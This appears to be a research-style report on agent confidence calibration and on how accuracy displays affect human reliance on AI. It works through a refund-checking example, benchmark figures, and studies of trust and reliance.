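The best results come from GAIA, the benchmark of open-ended questions. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.80 for the top-ranked agent. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Newer models were not reliably better at predicting which GAIA questions they would get wrong, and some were worse than their predecessors.

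On τ-bench's airline tasks, which are closer to refund handling, Rabanser and colleagues describe overconfidence as severe and say that only the newer Claude models showed modest improvement. The tracker's figures for GPT-5.5 look better. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 79.5%, an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.72, while its *taubench airline* page for GPT-5.2 lists an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57 on the same tasks.

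Some of that progress may come from higher accuracy rather than better predictions of when the agent will succeed. At GPT-5.5's accuracy, an agent that said 90% every time would also have an ECE of about 0.11. GPT-5.5's Brier score on these tasks is 0.156, while always stating its average accuracy of 79.5% would score 0.163, so its stated confidence predicts success only slightly better than its average accuracy does. The improvement is larger on GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 implies a Brier score of about 0.20, compared with 0.23 for always stating its 62.8% accuracy.

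The airline figures are also based on few failures. Each agent attempts 26 tasks five times each, and GPT-5.5 failed about 27 of its 130 runs, probably including repeated failures on the same tasks. The printed AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, so some scores may be too low.

The faulty answer keys in the full set of airline tasks make both calibration and discrimination look worse. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* page, which covers a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, includes the faulty tasks and lists an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page leaves out those tasks and lists an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.75.

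Other models and tasks give worse results. In Matsnev's tests on shopping, household and website tasks, GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

### Learning from past runs

HTC gave much better probabilities than asking the agent for its confidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.10 and 0.71 for HTC. This comparison somewhat favors HTC, which was trained on labelled runs, while the stated confidence was not. A fairer comparison is with the average token probability in the last step after temperature scaling, which also uses labels. That method had an ECE of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.61, so most of HTC's advantage over it was in separating successes from failures.

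On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, HTC cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64, because it had mainly learned that the agent was rarely right. Temperature scaling of the last step's token probabilities left the ECE at 0.44, probably because it can lower a high confidence towards 50% but never below.

Zhang and colleagues used six models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and an AI grader supplied the labels. Seven of their eight benchmarks consist of questions and problems that agents answered using tools. Only GAIA was meant to test agents on open-ended tasks, so the results may not apply to an agent that changes records and moves money.

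Mammen and colleagues compared HTC with their probe on tasks in which agents used a command line, queried a database or wrote Python, with at most ten turns. The agents ran on three small open models: the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. The probe had the higher AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Its scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and HTC's from 0.58 to 0.80.

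In the same study, recalibrated token probabilities for DeepSeek-Coder's Python tasks were well calibrated (ECE of 0.002) but barely distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.52).

The probe adds almost no computing time, because it reads internal representations that the model produces anyway. It is not known whether the probe would work as well on the large models behind commercial agents, and only someone with access to those models' internals could test this.

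A developer can also train the agent to state more accurate confidence figures. Hathidara did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on simulated household chores described in text. The agent attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at every step. Training rewarded it for figures close to the eventual outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one test before training, with randomness switched off, the agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks.

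Training lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara warns that much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Its ability to distinguish successful runs from failed ones improved less. Over the first three steps of a run, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

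The trained agent was better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but it wasn't detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On a second set of text-based games, it did improve at telling attempts apart, but only early in the run.

### Ranking claims or reading off probabilities

An agent's raw confidence figures are not safe to read as probabilities. After recalibration on labelled tasks of the same kind, they can serve as success rates for groups of tasks, as the results for HTC and Platt scaling show. The correction depends on how often the agent succeeds, so it can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. If harder claims lower the refund agent's accuracy from 74% to 62% but its stated confidence doesn't fall, the recalibrated figures will be 12 points too high on average. When stated confidence distinguishes successes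 from failures only about as well as chance, recalibration moves every figure close to the average success rate, which the manager already knows from running accuracy.

Ranking claims for review requires discrimination but not calibration. When agents are simply asked for their confidence, the AUROCs above range from 0.51 on coding tasks to 0.80 on GAIA, so a retailer has to measure on its own claims whether its agent's ranking is useful. The refund agent's AUROC of 0.65 comes from 500 labelled claims, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.70, so its ranking is clearly better than chance. With only 50 claims, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.82, and the manager couldn't rule out that the ranking was no better than chance.

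If the refund agent resembles Hathidara's, its low confidence figures mostly mark claims that are hard for it, and a chance mistake on an easy claim will still get a high figure. The manager can review the claims with the lowest confidence first, but she should also check a few high-confidence claims at random.

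## Which decisions should these numbers change?

The refunds manager's main decision about each claim is whether to check it. Suppose a check costs $6 of staff time and catches every error, and an error that slips through costs $30 on average. If the agent has a probability p of being right, an unchecked claim costs (1 − p) × $30 on average. She should skip the check when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a check

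With these prices, that means skipping it when p is above 80%. The total cost of the 500 claims depends on where she gets p:

- If she checks nothing, the 130 errors cost $3,900.
- Running accuracy gives every claim the same p, 74%. That is below 80%, so she checks all 500 claims, for $3,000.
- If she trusts the agent's stated confidence, she skips the 300 claims at 85% and 95%. The other 200 checks cost $1,200 and the 55 errors she misses cost $1,650, which makes $2,850.
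- The calibration plot tells her that claims at 85% were right only 75% of the time, so she skips only the 200 claims at 95%. She pays $1,800 for 300 checks and $900 for 30 errors, or $2,700.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that when every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm, the cheapest policy is to review all actions or none. The exception is an agent whose errors spread into its later actions. Reviewing only some actions can then be best, even when a single error costs less than a review.

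The $2,700 is slightly optimistic, because the manager applied the plot to the same claims it was made from. The true success rate at 95% confidence could be as low as 79%. In that case, each skipped check would lose her 30 cents on average, or $60 for the whole group. The loss would be small because 79% is close to the threshold.

The plot also needs labels, and a label costs about as much as a check. The first 500 cost nothing extra because she would have checked every claim anyway, based on the 74% average. After that, she has to keep auditing the claims she skips. Auditing a random 20 of them costs $120 and saves about $90 by catching about three errors, so it reduces the plot's $300 savings by about $30.

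### When the plot saves nothing

If a check costs $3, the threshold rises to 90%. No group of claims has a success rate that high, so the manager would check everything whether using the plot or the average.

| Cost of a check | Skip above | Using the average | Using stated confidence | Using the plot | Plot saves, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 90% | $1,500 (check all) | $1,800 | $1,500 | $0 |
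| $6 | 80% | $3,000 (check all) | $2,850 | $2,700 | $300 |
| $9 | 70% | $3,900 (check none) | $3,600 | $3,450 | $450 |
| $15 | 50% | $3,900 (check none) | $3,900 | $3,900 | $0 |

A display is useful only if it changes a decision. For this agent, the plot changes the manager's decisions only if a check costs between $4.50 and $12. At $3 a check, showing her the agent's stated confidence is worse than showing her no confidence figure, because it leads her to skip 200 checks that were worth making.

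Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration this way, by how much a decision-maker would gain from corrected predictions. In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and a 60% chance on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. The refund agent's ECE is less than half that, yet its miscalibration costs the manager $150 when a check costs $6 and $300 when a check costs $3.

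ECE can also change sharply when stated confidence barely changes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey of calibration measures, gives an example that also applies to agents. An agent that is right half the time and always states 50% has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 50.1% when it is right and 49.9% when it is wrong, its ECE rises to almost 0.5, even though its confidence is now lower on every error than on any correct answer.

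### The threshold moves

The $30 is an average, so a manager who knows the value of each claim can do better by setting a threshold for each one. If a wrong decision about a television would cost $200, she should skip the check only when confidence is above 97%. For a $15 error, 60% confidence is enough. A display for refunds should therefore show the amount at stake next to the confidence.

The delay caused by a check also varies. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts while other work waits. When the queue is long, each minute of checking delays everything behind it, so reviewers rationally let more drafts through. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, and the error risk at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from about 11% to 33%. The same could happen to the refunds team during the Christmas rush, when it would check a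 smaller share of its risky claims just as the agent was making more errors.

Reviewers also miss errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for this by subtracting the risk that remains after review. If 5% of checked refunds are still wrong, the threshold falls from 80% to 75%.

### When the person may be less accurate than the agent

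Often the alternative to accepting the agent's result is to do the task by hand, and then the person's own accuracy matters. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the rule for this case. Accept the AI's result if

confidence ≥ person's accuracy − (cost of doing the task / cost of an error)

If the person never makes mistakes, the task costs $6 and an error costs $30, this gives 80% again. If the person's time is free, the better choice is to follow the person or the agent, whichever is more likely to be right.

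A new clerk who is right on 60% of claims, and whose time costs nothing, should always follow the agent, because it does at least that well in every confidence group. The clerk's decisions will then be right 74% of the time. An expert who is right on 80% of claims should follow the agent only on the 200 claims at 95% confidence, where it is right 85% of the time. She would then get 410 of the 500 right, or 82%, which is better than either of them alone. If she looked only at running accuracy, she would ignore the agent on every claim, because its 74% is below her 80%.

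An expert who is right 90% of the time has no reason to follow this agent except to save time. If her work costs $6 a claim, her threshold for accepting a result is 70%, and she should accept the results at 85% and 95% confidence.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every task. That is unlikely for refunds, because a missing receipt makes a claim harder for people too. The manager would need her staff's success rate in each confidence group to apply the rule properly, and the agent's display doesn't include it.

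By the same rule, the most accurate agent may not be the most useful one. If the refund agent got eight more claims right among the 100 with the lowest confidence, its accuracy would rise by 1.6 points, but the manager would save nothing because she checks those claims anyway. If it instead got eight more right among the unchecked claims with 95% confidence, she would save $240.

### How experiments measure reliance

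The manager who skips the checks at 95% confidence overrelies 30 times by the usual definition, once for each error she accepts, even though no other policy based on the plot would have cost her less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging people in hindsight this way. They compare a person's results with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. The baseline is the accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher, which is 80% for the first expert. The benchmark is the accuracy of the best case-by-case choice between the two, which is 82%.

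They then split any shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. If the expert followed the agent on all 300 claims at 85% confidence or above, she would get 81% right and lose one point this way. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. If she followed the agent on 200 claims picked at random, she would get only 77.6% right, even though 200 is the right number. (Guo and colleagues count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, which this example ignores for simplicity.)

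In principle, running accuracy can reduce the first loss and confidence can reduce the second. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Most experiments use simpler counts. Participants usually decide, see the AI's answer, then decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 used this procedure.

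Suppose the new clerk and the agent each decide whether to pay or refuse 100 claims. Both are right on 45, only the agent is right on 29, only the clerk is right on 15, and both are wrong on 11. The clerk keeps his answer when the agent agrees. The table compares his final decisions without a display and with two invented ones, using measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and other studies report:

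| Measure | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: final decisions that match the agent's | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| Switching: disagreements in which he adopts the agent's answer | 66% | 89% | 57% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Relative AI reliance: adopts the agent's answer when only the agent is right | 69% | 90% | 76% |
| Relative self-reliance: keeps his answer when only he is right | 40% | 13% | 80% |
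| Overreliance: accepts the agent's answer when it is wrong | 77% | 92% | 54% |

Display A would look better in a study that measured only agreement or switching. It raises the clerk's accuracy by two points, but only because he more often follows the agent, which is more accurate than he is. He is worse at noticing the agent's errors, and would be more accurate still (74%) if he accepted all of its answers. With display B, he agrees with the agent less often and is more accurate than it is.

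Even with display B, overreliance is 54%, mostly because of the 11 claims that the clerk and the agent both got wrong. The agent didn't change the clerk's mind on any of these. The two relative measures leave such cases out, and about half of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use those measures. Accuracy remains the most common measure, used in 16 of the studies.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call the two effects the quantity and the quality of reliance. If an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it 70% of the time, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which decisions the person overrides. For someone who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, it works out as

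final accuracy = (1 − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × share followed

If an agent is right 74% of the time on two-choice questions, a person who follows its answers at random would be right 60% of the time when following 70% of them, and 69% of the time when following 90%. A display that raises accuracy by nine points in an experiment may therefore have taught people nothing about when the agent fails. Researchers have to report both accuracy and how often people agreed with the agent to show whether it did.

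### Trust and speed are poor substitutes

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the AI. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust and reliance can each occur without the other. For example, the refunds manager might skip checks because she has a backlog, even though she trusts the agent no more than before.

A good display can lower trust. When each check costs $6, the manager who sees from the plot that the agent is overconfident accepts 200 results unchecked instead of 300, and saves $150. She would report less trust on a questionnaire and show less reliance in a log, but her decisions would be better.

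Time saved can mislead in the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check a draft. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average. A worker who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are included. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes.

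Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, so the results may not apply to people. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) question whether matching trust to an AI's trustworthiness should be the general goal. They accept this goal for "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all their options or may still be working out what they want. They imagine a hiker at a fork in fog. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the storm, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool was justified,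 but nobody had asked whether taking the shorter path was the right goal, or whether to wait or turn back.

Their objection also applies to Guo and colleagues' framework, which requires known payoffs and a correct answer for each case. Benk and Sokol would instead judge the decision process by whether it reflected the person's goals and used a suitable strategy. They admit this is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success.

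The criticism matters little for routine refunds, where a written policy settles most claims and the retailer can estimate what an error costs. It matters more if the manager asks the agent whether to make the refund policy more generous. No outcome label would show whether that advice was right, so neither running accuracy nor a calibration plot could cover it. Even for routine claims, the manager has a third option besides accepting and checking. She can ask the customer for a photograph, which may cost less than either when there is little evidence. An experiment that offers participants only "accept" or "reject" can't show whether a display would prompt them to ask.

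## Does showing accuracy help people decide when to rely on AI?

Showing people an AI's accuracy changes how often they follow it, but there is much less evidence that it helps them judge when to follow it. Most experiments measured only how often people followed the AI or how much they said they trusted it. Nearly all used short tasks that a person could do as quickly as the AI, which is unlike supervising an agent.

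### People who were told the machine was better

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the experiments that come closest to testing a running tally. Students looked at about 200 photographs of army terrain, each for three quarters of a second. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. The students said whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were, then saw a computer program's answer. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the program had made.

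The students then chose whether their own decisions or the program's would earn them a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of the students who had just learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, the program had made half as many errors as the student over 200 trials, and 67% of students still ignored it.

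Students who chose to rely on themselves couldn't reasonably attribute the program's better record to chance. If a student made 40 errors in 200 trials and the program made 20, the program was almost certainly better. But a student with 80% accuracy would earn $4.00 on average, compared with $4.50 from a program with 90% accuracy, so some students may have been willing to give up 50 cents for the satisfaction of relying on their own judgment.

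*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) lists three ways people go wrong. They may not realise they can choose between using the machine and doing the work themselves. They may misjudge how good each option is. Or they may know which option is better and choose the other one anyway. An accuracy figure directly addresses only the second problem.

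Some evidence supports both the second and the third. When Dzindolet and colleagues asked students in one experiment to explain their choice, nearly a quarter wrote that they trusted the program less than themselves. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, studied what they call John Henry effects, after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. They hypothesized that people become less willing to use automation the more they have invested in doing well without it. If that is right, the refund clerks who take the most pride in their work may be the hardest to persuade with a display.

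Seeing the program's individual errors also seems to affect how well people judge when to rely on it. In another of the soldier-detection experiments, only students who got continuous feedback on accuracy and couldn't see those errors relied on the program appropriately. This is probably because students notice when the program misses a soldier they clearly saw, but when it finds one they missed, they may assume it is wrong.

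The refunds manager is in a similar position, because she reads complaints about the agent's errors but hears nothing about most of the claims it settled correctly. She can't avoid seeing the errors, since someone has to fix them, so even with a running tally, these vivid failures would still influence her judgment.

### It matters who answers first

The same research group found the opposite problem when the program gave its verdict first. The researchers told students that the program was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students saw each photograph, then the program's verdict, and then gave their own answer. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the program was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they were more likely to follow a wrong verdict than to reject a right one. This was true at all three accuracy levels.

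Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison between the two sets of experiments indirect evidence. The studies differed in more than the order of the answers, since one asked for a decision about each photograph and the other for a single choice at the end. The order still matters when applying this research to agents, because an agent normally finishes its work before a person looks at it. The refunds manager sees that the agent has refused claim 501 before she forms her own view, so she is probably more like the students who relied on the program too much.

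In most of the later experiments, people give their own answer before they see the AI's, which may make them seem more stubborn than they would be when reviewing an agent's finished work.

The single choice at the end resembles deciding whether to hand a type of work to an agent at all. But the students could gain only a few coupons by handing over the work. A retailer has a stronger reason to delegate refunds to an agent, because it saves staff time on every claim.

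People may also rarely revisit such a decision. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between automatic and manual control at any time, but they rarely switched within a session, even after a subsystem failed. If managers behave the same way, a change in running accuracy may not affect what they delegate unless someone asks them to review the decision.

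### Stated accuracy and a tally

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested the effects of both stated and observed accuracy in three experiments with almost 3,800 people. Participants read about a real speed date and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 dates, a screen showed how accurate the participant and the model had each been so far, which was in effect a running accuracy display updated once. Participants then judged another 20 dates. They never learned the outcome of any single date.

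In the first experiment, some participants were told that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and others were given no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model was right on 80% of the first 20 dates. Before the feedback screen, people told 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the others. People told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. The refund agent's 74% is close to those lower figures, so quoting it to new users might not much change how often they follow the agent.

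Stated accuracy mattered less after the feedback screen. It explained about 6% of the variation in switching (how often people who disagreed with the model adopted its answer) before the screen and 1.4% afterwards.

People who were told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% agreed with it more often afterwards. Yin and colleagues think this is because people compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 3.4% of participants had been at least as accurate as the model, so nearly everyone saw on the screen that it had done better than they had.

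In the second experiment, some participants expected the model to be 90% accurate but saw that it was 55% accurate. Those who had scored below 55% themselves did not clearly start to follow the model more. Seeing 55% accuracy also removed any measurable difference between people who had expected 60% and people who had expected 90%.

The third experiment isolated the effect of the tally. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates, depending on the group, and then made the same predictions for everyone on the last 20. People who had seen a higher tally followed those predictions more often, whatever the stated accuracy. Stated accuracy still had some influence, probably because this experiment compared 50% with 90%, a wider gap than in the second experiment.

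Yin and colleagues measured agreement, switching and self-reported trust, but did not report whether people's final predictions were more accurate. Following the model more often probably helped in this setting, because the model was more accurate than almost everyone. But following an agent more often would make an expert clerk less accurate if the clerk is right on 80% of refund claims and the agent on 74%.

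The feedback screen showed people their own accuracy as well as the model's. Most performance displays for agents leave out the person's accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so they can learn how accurate they are. The retailer could do something similar by including some claims settled by staff in the blind audit of the agent's claims. The manager would then know which clerks are more accurate than the agent.

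### How much should 20 results count?

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) added the model's confidence to the same speed-dating task. They assigned 1,224 people to eight groups, one for each combination of stated accuracy (60% or 90%), observed accuracy (55% or 95%) and confidence (50–80% or 80–100%). Each person made 40 predictions, with a feedback screen after the first 20. On the last 20 dates, all the models gave the same answers, and 16 were correct.

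The table shows how much each factor affected people on those last 20 dates. The figures are differences between the high and low groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Factor | Belief that a prediction is right | Agreement | Switching | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
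| Confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

High confidence made people believe that the model was more likely to be right, but it did not make them follow the model more. Observed accuracy had a large effect on whether they followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. The question measuring people's belief used the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score, so they may have answered with a number close to the one they had just seen.

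The comparison somewhat favours observed accuracy, because its two levels were 40 points apart, while the midpoints of the confidence ranges were 25 points apart. The experiment compared confident models with less confident ones, so it did not test whether people follow the same model more on tasks where it is more confident. The refunds manager would use confidence in this second way.

A tally from only 20 tasks can be strong evidence if it is far below the stated accuracy, though Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too heavily on one. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer of 20 tasks right is about 1 in 17,000. People who were told the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% were therefore right to doubt that the stated figure applied to the dates they were judging.

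By contrast, a result of 16 out of 20 should hardly change the mind of someone who trusts the earlier test, because a model with 90% accuracy scores that low or lower about 13% of the time.

Twenty results are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval is 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. On the next 20 dates, the model was right 80% of the time for everyone, so both tallies misled people about its later accuracy. The researchers had picked the first 20 dates to produce these extremes, but a change in the mix of refund claims could have a similar effect.

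This experiment also measured what people believed about the model and how much they followed it, but the paper does not report how accurate their final decisions were. On their own, participants were right on 63% of the last 20 dates. Seeing an accurate record of the model's performance on the first 20 probably left participants worse off when the model had done badly, because they then followed it less.

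### What people use when they have no figure

When people see no accuracy figure for an AI, they often judge it by whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) showed this with 301 people and another set of speed dates. For the first 20 dates, most people in a pilot study had felt sure of their answers but were often wrong. Every participant's model was right on 70% of these dates, but the researchers varied which ones it got right, so it agreed with participants on about 45%, 67% or 90% of the dates, depending on the group.

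For ten further dates, the model gave everyone the same answers. People whose model had agreed with them more often followed it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, although it was no more accurate than other people's models. They also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

Agreement with a person can be a useful sign of an agent's accuracy. Suppose a manager is right on 80% of refund claims and her errors are unrelated to the agent's. She would agree on 64% of claims with an agent that is 74% accurate, and on 74% of claims with one that is 90% accurate. Judging by agreement fails when she and the agent make the same mistake. If she wrongly believes that the policy never covers opened boxes, an agent that refuses all such claims will look reliable to her, and one that applies the policy correctly will look faulty.

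In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin showed participants the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 dates. Accuracy then significantly affected how often people followed the model, but the model's agreement with them had no significant overall effect. This is probably the best evidence that showing an overall figure can do some good, because people used it in place of agreement, which can make an AI look better for sharing its user's mistakes.

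But people who saw the higher figure followed the model more both on dates it got right and on dates it got wrong, with no sign that they had become better at spotting its errors. One would expect this from a figure that is the same for every task.

A third experiment, again with no accuracy figure, shows that people consider more than how often the model agrees with them. People followed the model less after disagreeing with it on dates they felt sure about, if most of their agreements had also been on such dates. These disagreements made no clear difference among people who had agreed with it mainly on dates they were unsure about. The results cover 308 of the 402 participants because Lu and Yin excluded others to keep the level of agreement similar across groups.

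The refunds manager may have even fewer chances to compare herself with the agent than the people in these experiments, who all answered every question before seeing the model's answer. She delegates claims so that she doesn't have to settle them, and she may form her impression from the few files she opens.

### Showing the outcome of each task

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed giving feedback after every trial, so that people keep learning how reliable a machine is. Twenty years later, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of feedback in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the probability that a speed-dating couple would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Half the groups then learned what the couple had decided before moving on to the next couple.

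This study measured both reliance and the quality of decisions. Its measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its estimate. The quality measure is the distance between their final estimate and the outcome. A second date counts as 100% and no second date as 0%.

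Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It lowered people's error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the reduction was about 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

The study's breakdown of individual estimates helps to explain the gap. These figures combine both experiments and cover the groups that saw no explanation of how the AI worked:

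| After seeing the AI's estimate | Outcomes hidden | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that got better | 57% | 57% |
| Estimates that got worse | 21% | 23% |
| Average change in error when better | −31% | −43% |
| Average change in error when worse | +62% | +72% |
| Overall change in error | −14.6% | −18.5% |

With feedback, people moved further towards the AI's answers, but their revisions were no more likely to help. They gained more when the AI was right and lost more when it was wrong. The AI was better than they were on average, so their overall results improved slightly. If it had been worse than its users, the same behaviour would probably have raised their error.

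When following the AI left people worse off even once, they gave its next estimate less weight, and their next error tended to be larger. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. But it fits the soldier experiments, in which people seemed to do better when they couldn't see each mistake.

Participants in this study learned every outcome immediately, but the retailer mostly learns of errors from complaints. A display that listed outcomes as they arrived would at first show the manager more failures than successes, and she might use the agent less for no good reason. A random audit would give her a fairer sample.

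People don't seem to get much better at judging an AI through experience if they never find out the correct answers. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 cases to 418 people in the UK. In each case, an AI had judged whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Participants saw the AI's cancer score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. They were not told the correct diagnoses, and their judgements of the AI did not become more accurate as they went through the cases.

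A warning before the task began helped somewhat. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. This was the only introduction that reliably improved the match between people's ratings of individual cases and the AI's performance. Participants judged trust and accuracy but did not have to decide whether to act on a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the warning would have improved decisions.

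### Telling people to be careful

Some systems respond to misplaced trust by giving the user an instruction. In a University of Western Australia study, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed missions for uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received "trust calibration feedback", a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make them better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

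This result is weak evidence about accuracy displays, because the message contained no accuracy figure. But the study measured decision quality, and its task is closer to agent supervision than speed dating is, since people had to judge a recommended action against other information on a screen. Making the automation more transparent did help participants use it more accurately and decide faster, and they reported a lower workload.

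A warning to be careful doesn't identify which part of a recommendation to doubt. If the refund display shows only such a warning when running accuracy drops, staff may not know what to look for. A message that the agent has been misreading one recall notice would give them something to check.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that helping people understand an AI system's stated accuracy does not necessarily improve their reliance on it or the results they achieve with it.

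### When accuracy changes over time

Agents change with each new version, so people need to notice improvements as well as declines. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied this with a simple task in which people used automated recommendations to help identify the dominant colour in an image. Over 300 trials, the accuracy of the recommendations rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another.

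Trust fell appropriately in the second group, but it also fell in the first, even though the recommendations were getting better. In a further experiment, trust did rise as accuracy rose from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

The results measure trust, so they don't show how much worse people's decisions became. But they suggest a use for a running accuracy display that the other studies haven't tested. Someone who has given up on an early version of an agent may not try it often enough to discover that a later version works. A chart comparing the accuracy of the two versions could show them. For the refunds manager, the most useful figure would be the new version's accuracy on past claims, because she could see it before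 deciding whether to try the agent again.

People might not believe the chart, since most students in the soldier experiments disregarded a clear difference in error counts. One result from research on alarms is more hopeful. People start to ignore real alarms after many false ones, but Dzindolet and colleagues cite work by Bliss and colleagues in which people did this less when told how trustworthy the alarm was.

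### Users of real agents

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy used field data from Claude Code, its programming agent, to examine how people's supervision changes as they gain experience. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

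These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. A user who lets the agent run has to watch and step in when something looks wrong. So more automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean less supervision.

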